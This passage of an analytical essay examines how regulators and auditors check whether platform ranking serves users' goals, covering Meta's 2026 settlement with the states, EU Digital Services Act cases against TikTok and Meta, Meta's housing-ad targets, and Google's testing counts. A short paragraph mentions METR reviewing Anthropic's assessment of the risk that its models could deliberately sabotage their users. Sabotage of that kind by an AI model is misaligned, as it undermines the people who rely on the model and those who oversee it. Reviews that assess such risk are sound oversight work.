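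Much of the order concerns the design of the two apps. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide like counts from them, offer them a feed without personalised ranking, and respond to 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. It has six months to make the product changes.

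Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, describe the settlement's accountability section, which requires Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, drawn from both political parties, to agree on an independent auditor. The auditor gets access to the staff, systems, raw data and internal messages needed to evaluate how Meta has implemented the terms, and can take any concern directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The audits last five years, half as long as the payments, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*.

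This is far more access than outsiders usually get. The researchers who compared feeds on Twitter and X had to recruit users and never saw the company's list of launches. An auditor at Meta could also ask for the kind of figures that a lawyer told Instagram's designers to remove from their slides in 2023.

### Whether the auditor will measure harm

The Wisconsin Department of Justice says the auditor and the states' committee will regularly assess "both the implementation and efficacy" of the new features. The access clause, as Bansal and Hendrix describe it, mentions only implementation. The difference matters for features like the two-hour limit. An auditor can easily check that the app locks after two hours. With more work, the auditor can find out whether teenagers then stop or continue on a second account with a false age. Neither check would show whether they sleep better or feel less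 distressed, which was the point of the lawsuit.

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argues that its rivals should adopt the limits it agreed to, because teenagers who are restricted on one app "simply move to another". If so, time on Instagram could fall by an hour a day while total time on social media stayed the same. Meta's records would suggest that the limits had worked, and an auditor who saw only those records could not tell that teenagers had moved to other apps.

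The six-hour rule for reports is also a proxy. Meta could meet it by rejecting reports quickly, much as English hospitals met their four-hour target by keeping patients in ambulances. An auditor could guard against this by asking independent reviewers to judge a random sample of Meta's answers.

Even the rule for tightening the limits does not depend on measured harm. If the other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit drops from two hours to one and the night block grows to nine hours. Evidence that two hours is too much, or that the limit has no effect, would not trigger either change.

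Measuring the effect on teenagers would not be especially expensive. Because the default limits stop at 18, an auditor could survey users in the months before and after that birthday. If 20% of 17-year-olds said something on Instagram had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, the usual sample-size rule suggests that about 6,400 answers per group would be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. Many people also leave school at about that age, so the comparison would need adjusting, perhaps with answers from people of the same age who do not use Instagram. But the survey would not need a holdout group, so nobody would have to go without a safeguard for the test.

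### Criticism of the deal, and the case for it

Arturo Béjar, the former Meta employee who testified at the trial, wants "effectiveness obligations", which would require Meta to produce substantially better results than its earlier safety features did. He told Bansal and Hendrix that the level of harm "must be independently measured" and should reflect what young people experience. This is the most important criticism because it asks for both goal monitoring and a duty to act on the results.

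Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the non-profit Integrity Institute, welcomes the auditor but notes that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents could not judge how likely the platform is to put their child in contact with dangerous people. Secrecy has some merit, since publicity can discourage measurement and staff may speak more freely to an auditor who does not publish. But the states could have kept internal messages confidential and still required Meta to publish a few figures, such as the share of teenagers who saw content about self-harm in the past week.

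In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), the law professor Matthew Lawrence calls the settlement a "Trojan horse" that steers the country towards self-regulation, which industries easily capture. Lawrence also saw no real disclosure of harm in it, but stressed that this was an early reaction after an hour with the text. "Self-regulation" seems too strong a term for a court order backed by a committee of state officials. The worry about capture is more reasonable, because Meta must approve the auditor's appointment. In the same discussion, Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objected that the settlement leaves personalisation, the main driver of Meta's business, largely untouched.

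The states' best argument for settling is that they got changes within months. A verdict would have come later, Meta could have appealed, and the states might have lost. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that both sides compromise in any settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. New Mexico, which won its own court order against Meta earlier in August, could not get an auditor, according to Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*. The judgment also forbids Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. That could discourage claims like Mosseri's about Take a Break, which publicised how many users kept the feature on but not how few had tried it.

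Meta has also promised to set up an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent. The foundation could study well-being directly, which would fill the largest gap in the audit. But users who consent may differ from those who do not, and heavy users who are embarrassed by their habits might be the least willing to share their data.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's approach starts with the platform's own assessment. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" their services create at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. The risks include harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Each platform must consider how its recommender and advertising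 systems contribute to these risks, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those it finds, which can include changing how it ranks content.

Every year an outside firm audits whether the platform has met these duties. The platform chooses and pays the firm, but the fee may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will do something else. The platform must also publish the audit report and its risk assessment, with confidential parts removed. The first reports came out in late 2024.

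An auditor checks compliance, which here includes having effective measures, so in principle the auditor should also look at outcomes. But the platform decides which outcomes to track, and it can document an assessment carefully while leaving out the indicators that would have revealed a problem.

The Act therefore gives researchers a right to request access to public posts. Since October 2025, those approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. If platforms cooperate, this could remove much of the delay and expense of recruiting users. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing such access.

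### The Commission's cases against feeds

In February 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations could harm users' well-being (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026)). In the Commission's view, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok can measure both without surveying users. If the finding stands, the company had the data for a better assessment but chose other indicators.

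A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). EUbusiness reports that the Commission's investigators used TikTok's own risk assessments, internal data and documents, along with published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction.

In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll. Meta's American settlement leaves infinite scroll in place.

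The Commission's November 2026 findings come closer to addressing proxies than any other regulator's work. They concern "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's feed shows a user more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. According to the Commission's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more. On this view, TikTok's feed makes the same mistake as the host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example who keeps refilling the crisps.

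Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators found that it had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards. TikTok had introduced a safeguard against runs of distressing videos in 2021, but withheld it from 10% of its American users. TikTok calls the new findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), and the Commission stresses that they do not prejudge the outcome.

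After preliminary findings, a company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether it broke the law. Reaching that stage can take years. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach preliminary findings on addictive design and almost three to reach those on rabbit holes. A platform can change its ranking hundreds of times in that period.

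The maximum fine, 6% of worldwide yearly turnover, is large enough to affect a company's decisions. For TikTok's parent, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for revenue of 186 billion dollars in 2025, it would be about 11 billion dollars. Meta, by comparison, expected fines of at most 1 billion dollars over scam advertising. But the maximum deters companies only if they expect to pay something close to it, and X's fine of 120 million euros gives them little reason to expect that.

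### Housing ads, with a number to meet

Neither the Act nor the settlement limits how much harm a feed may do. Meta's 2022 agreement with the US Department of Justice, which had sued the company for breaking the law against housing discrimination, did set a limit for a narrower problem. A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses some targeting criteria, and everyone who meets them is in the *eligible audience*. The auction then favours the people most likely to respond, so the *actual audience* can differ from the eligible one by sex or race even if the landlord wants to reach everybody.

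Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. Once an ad has reached enough people, the system compares the make-up of its audience so far with that of the eligible audience. If they differ too much, it changes the ad's chances in later auctions, then measures again. Meta does not ask American users their race, so it estimates the racial make-up of groups from surnames and postal areas.

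In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year. Meta had to keep the difference between the eligible audience and the audience that saw the ad to at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when comparing by sex, and for 81.0% when comparing by estimated race or ethnicity. For example, if women made up half of the eligible audience, an ad would meet the limit if between 40% and 60% of its impressions (the times it appeared on a screen) went to women.

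Meta and the US Department of Justice chose a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to verify the results, and the court had the final say in any dispute, according to Marketing Dive. Guidehouse reported about every four months, much more often than a yearly audit would, and the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* lists five of its reports by the end of 2024. A numerical target also leaves less room for argument about whether the company has done enough.

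But the target is a proxy for fair access to housing, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows several ways Meta could meet it without giving anyone a better chance of finding a home. The agreement counts impressions rather than people. If 100 women see an ad five times each and 500 men see it once each, both groups receive 500 impressions, even though five times as many men as women have seen the ad.

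Meta could also reduce the difference by showing an ad to fewer people. If 300 women and 700 men would have seen an ad, withholding it from 400 of the men produces an equal split without showing it to any more women. Because the target is a share of ads, a campaign with a million impressions counts the same as one with a few thousand, so Meta could apply the system only to small advertisers.

Imana and colleagues then bought real ads to test the system in practice. It reduced the differences between audiences, so Meta had not simply faked compliance. But it also made each person more expensive to reach, so fewer people see a housing ad for the same budget. The extra expense was avoidable, because an alternative method they tested reached more people in every group at a lower cost. They did this without inside access, using only the tools that Meta offers to any advertiser. Guidehouse's task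 was to verify the agreed numbers, which a reviewer could do perfectly without discovering any of these problems.

The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. A fixed end date is better suited to repairing a single fault than to overseeing an auction whose models keep learning from new data. A difference that Meta had reduced in 2024 could grow again after the last report, and outsiders would have to buy more test ads to detect it.

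### Reviews of AI developers

Outside review of companies that develop AI models is newer. The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, meaning that a model would deliberately undermine the people or organisations using it. METR saw material that Anthropic left out of the public version. It agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was low but disputed some of the arguments for it.

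In the United States, outside audits of AI developers depend mainly on voluntary commitments. Unless someone sets a standard for them, each company and its auditor decide what to check, and the company decides how to respond to the results.

### Enforceable numbers and open questions

| Arrangement | What the outsider measures | How often | Whose data | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's settlement with the states | Mainly whether Meta has made the changes | Regular reports for five years | Meta's, with direct access | Meta, if the auditor finds a material weakness |
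| Digital Services Act | Whether the platform has assessed and reduced risks | Yearly audits, with slower investigations by the Commission | Mostly the platform's | The platform, which the Commission can fine |
| Housing-ads agreement | Differences in impressions between groups | About every four months | Meta's, including its estimates of race | Meta, under a court's supervision |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Whether the evidence supports a claim of low risk | One review of one report | Anthropic's, including unpublished material | Anthropic decides |

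The housing agreement had the clearest obligation and the narrowest measure. METR asked a question much closer to the goal, but it could not compel Anthropic to act on the answer. The clear obligation probably required a narrow measure, because a court needs a definite number to enforce. Once a company has to meet that number, its engineers will optimise for it. METR could weigh whatever evidence seemed relevant partly because its judgement had no automatic consequences.

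A regulator could deal with this by setting an enforceable numerical target and paying someone else to look for ways in which meeting it fails to serve the goal. Imana and colleagues looked for such failures in housing ads, but nobody had to respond to their findings. If the agreement had required Meta and the Justice Department to reconsider the targets whenever such evidence appeared, they could have started counting people instead of impressions while the court still had the power to make Meta comply.

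## What organisations spend on optimising and on checking

Platforms regularly publish what they spend on building their systems. They publish less about what they spend on checking them, and most of the figures they do publish on checking cover work other than goal monitoring.

### Money, computing and gains in time spent

Meta spent 39.4 billion dollars on research and development in the first half of 2026, 57% more than in the first half of 2025, according to its July results (Meta, 2026). The figure is reliable because it comes from the company's accounts. But it covers everything Meta develops, including chatbots and smart glasses, so outsiders cannot tell how much went into ranking posts and ads.

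Meta's capital spending has the same problem, because the new data centres also train chatbots and Meta may sell some of their computing power to other firms. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that this spending nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Writing for the Chinese business site DoNews, 杨 (2026) puts it at $34.9 billion for that quarter in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Meta (2026) gives a narrower measure in *2026*, reporting that it doubled the number of processors training its newest ad-ranking model in the last quarter of 2025.

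Meta also tells investors what it says the spending achieves. Mark Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 6% rise on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). For the following quarter, Meta credited them with rises of 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads. By mid-2026, time spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, "largely driven by" better ranking, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Executives' attributions like these are weaker evidence than a holdout experiment, and total time also grows when more people join.

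On the same call, finance chief Susan Li said that Meta's largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. That is about twice the 0.066% that one small ranking term had seemed to add before its effect faded. Even a very large release evidently changes sessions only slightly, though the 0.15% is not directly comparable with the annual growth in time spent, which combines many changes.

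Budgets can understate how fast optimisation strength is growing. Li said that AI agents now help test ranking changes. If agents make each trial cheaper, Meta can run more trials for the same money. Retraining a model every day, as LinkedIn does, also strengthens optimisation without appearing as a separate cost in any published accounts.

### What "safety spending" pays for

Platforms usually answer questions about checking with a total for safety and security. Facebook said in September 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion since 2016 and had 40,000 people on this work, up from 10,000 five years earlier (Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021)). A Meta executive told Canada's parliament in October 2024 that the company still had 40,000 people and had invested "more than $50 billion" since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024). Yet Meta (2026) put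 its spending over the last decade at more than $30 billion in a May 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley.

The executive may have meant Canadian dollars, in which case 50 billion would be about 36 billion US dollars and most of the conflict would disappear. Meta's income statement does not list safety spending separately, so it cannot settle the matter. The staff count of 40,000 almost certainly includes many contractors, because Meta had 75,472 employees in June 2026. The employee total still included about 8,000 people affected by job cuts in May, and Meta's results do not show how many of them worked on safety or on measuring users' satisfaction.

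TikTok says it spends 2 billion dollars a year on trust and safety, as Asia Business Daily's *TikTok Invests 2.8 Trillion Won Annually in Trust and Safety* (2025) reported in December. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, describes the staff only as "thousands of trust and safety professionals".

Most of the work that companies describe under this heading is finding and removing content that breaks rules. In its letter to Grassley, Meta says it removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts that had left sexualised comments or asked for sexual images, and sent 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in three months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts 344,000 removed ads for apps that make fake nude images. When TikTok promoted its $2 billion of safety spending in Thailand, it also cited more than 500 million removed videos,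 according to *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025).

This work is necessary, and for an ad auction it is fairly close to one of the goals, since users want honest ads. But it is little help in judging whether a feed's ranking serves its users. Most of the distressing videos that the 16-year-old in TikTok's holdout saw broke no rules, so a larger removal team would have left them in place. Counts of removals are also ambiguous, because they rise if a company catches a larger share of bad content or if there is more of it.

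The ratio of Meta's research budget to its safety spending therefore means very little. Taken at face value, the totals from 2021 and 2026 imply that Meta spent about 17 billion dollars on safety in under five years, or 3.6 billion a year. Research and development costs about 79 billion a year, or 22 dollars for each dollar of safety spending. If the Canadian total is read as US dollars, the ratio falls to about 7. Some of the money may also be counted in both figures, if Meta counts the engineers who build its detection software as research staff.

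According to 杨, Meta took a charge of 9.89 billion dollars in the third quarter for the states' settlement. That is nearly three years of safety spending at the same 3.6 billion a year.

The figures required by European law also focus on content removal. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. A reader can use these figures to check whether a platform has moderators who read Bulgarian, for example, but they don't measure whether Bulgarian users are glad of what the feed shows them. The Act also charges these platforms a yearly supervision fee of at most 0.05% of worldwide net income. A company with a profit of $50 billion would pay at most $25 million, which is less than Meta spends on research and development in three hours.

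### What measuring the goal involves

Facebook's surveys of people watching Reels are much closer to goal monitoring. Facebook asks randomly selected viewers to rate, from one to five, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for who gets asked and who replies.

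Meta had been using rules of thumb to infer people's interests. The surveys showed that when these rules marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. Li nevertheless told investors six months later that reshares and time spent were "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". A model trained on the survey answers raised agreement to 63.2%, so more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong.

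Meta then made the model's score an input to the ranking. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Like Kuaishou, Meta used the same survey to train the model and to evaluate it, so the company now needs a separate measure.

Facebook has more than 2 billion daily users but collects only thousands of survey answers a day. If the surveys bring in 5,000 answers a day, one test to detect a half-point fall in satisfaction would use every answer for two months, because it needs about 154,000 answers in each of two groups. Meta could collect more. Each extra survey interrupts someone, but the computing cost must be tiny compared with the cost of training the ranking models.

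Ad businesses have a stronger reason to pay for measurement, because advertisers want the goal achieved and can take their money elsewhere. Meta says its incremental attribution setting produces 24% more purchases and other actions caused by ads than the standard setting does, and the product reached a rate of several billion dollars a year within seven months of its launch. Nobody pays Meta in the same way for time that users are glad they spent on Instagram.

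Cognitive Tutor, ASSISTments and Khan Academy have been tested in randomised trials, but they are well-known products, so they are a poor guide to how many of the thousands of learning software products on sale have evidence of this kind.

### The three systems side by side

| | Feeds | Ad auctions | Learning software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Predicted likes, replies and viewing time | Predicted clicks and purchases | Estimated probability of knowing a skill |
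| Goal | Time users are glad to have spent | Sales the ad caused | Lasting learning |
| How often the proxy is measured | At every view | At every ad shown | After every answer |
| How often the goal is measured | Facebook video: thousands of survey answers a day. Most feeds: no known public figure | When someone runs a lift test or switches ads off. Share of ads tested: no known public figure | Yearly state tests in maths. ALEKS also asks random later questions |
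| Delay before the goal shows | Weeks to years | Weeks to months | Months to years |
| Who measures the goal | The platform, and sometimes outside researchers | The platform or the advertiser | States and schools, and sometimes the developer |
| Who can act | The platform, or a regulator or court after a long process | The advertiser can stop paying. Only the platform can change the auction | The school can drop the product. Only the developer can change the threshold |
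| Known limits on acting | TikTok weighed a safety test against its ability to measure daily users. Numerical limits: no known public figure | Meta's 0.15% limit on revenue lost through action against suspicious advertisers | No known public figure |
| Yearly spending on measuring the goal | No known public figure | No known public figure | No known public figure |

Meta's settlement with the states will add an outside auditor, but Meta will hire the auditor itself, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). Arturo Béjar also objects that Meta can still define harm (So, 2026, *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*).

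### Checks per launch at Google Search

Google publishes counts of both launches and checks for its search engine, so their ratio can be calculated without estimating budgets. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 4,781 launches and 16,871 live experiments in 2023. Google may run a live experiment before launching a change, usually starting with 0.1% of users and tracking behaviour such as clicks and abandoned searches.

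Google also employs outside raters. In 719,326 search quality tests, they judged how well pages answered a search. Google uses these ratings as a benchmark, and they do not directly affect the ranking. In 124,942 side-by-side experiments, raters compared results with and without a proposed change and chose the ones they preferred.

The amount of checking Google did per launch depends on which of two reasonable definitions is used. It ran 150 quality tests per launch, which measure quality by a route other than users' clicks, and 26 side-by-side experiments, which test whether a particular change makes results better. The first count is almost six times the second.

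They also show different trends. The table includes earlier counts from Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*.

| Year | Launches | Quality tests per launch | Side-by-side experiments per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,653 | 79 | 11 |
| 2018 | 3,234 | 184 | 14 |
| 2023 | 4,781 | 150 | 26 |

Between 2018 and 2023, Google's checking per launch fell by 18% on one definition and nearly doubled on the other, so the company's own figures could be used to praise or criticise it.

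The number of launches is a crude measure of optimisation strength too. Search Engine Roundtable points out that nobody outside Google knows how many launches changed the core ranking and how many moved a search box or changed a font. Google's count of "experiments" is even less helpful, because almost all of the 654,680 it announced for 2018 were raters' work and only 2.3% were live experiments on users.

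The counts also don't show how long Google watched each change. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* describes a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, of which more than 800 were active in June 2025. If the list was complete and Google was still starting about 17,000 live experiments a year, the average experiment lasted about 17 days. That is long enough to see whether people click more, but too short to detect slow changes in their habits.

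### What a company would have to disclose

A useful ratio would be the share of changes that a company checks against a measure of the goal that its engineers do not tune against. It would count only changes that could affect the goal, such as new ranking terms, retuned weights and retrained models. The company would have to report the cost of these checks separately from the cost of removing content.

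The company would also have to state how long each check lasted and the smallest decline it could detect. Otherwise, a thousand small surveys would look better than one holdout that could detect a decline the surveys would miss. Since a check matters only if someone can act on it, the company would also need to report how many changes it withdrew because of the results, and how much revenue or usage the people in charge were allowed to give up.

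A hypothetical entry for a feed might read: "We made 1,200 changes to the ranking this year. We checked 40 of them separately and the rest together in a one-year holdout, using a survey that we do not use for training. The holdout could detect a fall in satisfaction of half a percentage point. We withdrew six changes, and doing so reduced time spent by 0.3%." A company that runs such checks would already have nearly all of these numbers. Publishing them would reveal little that a competitor could copy, though lawyers and reporters could quote them when the company is in trouble.
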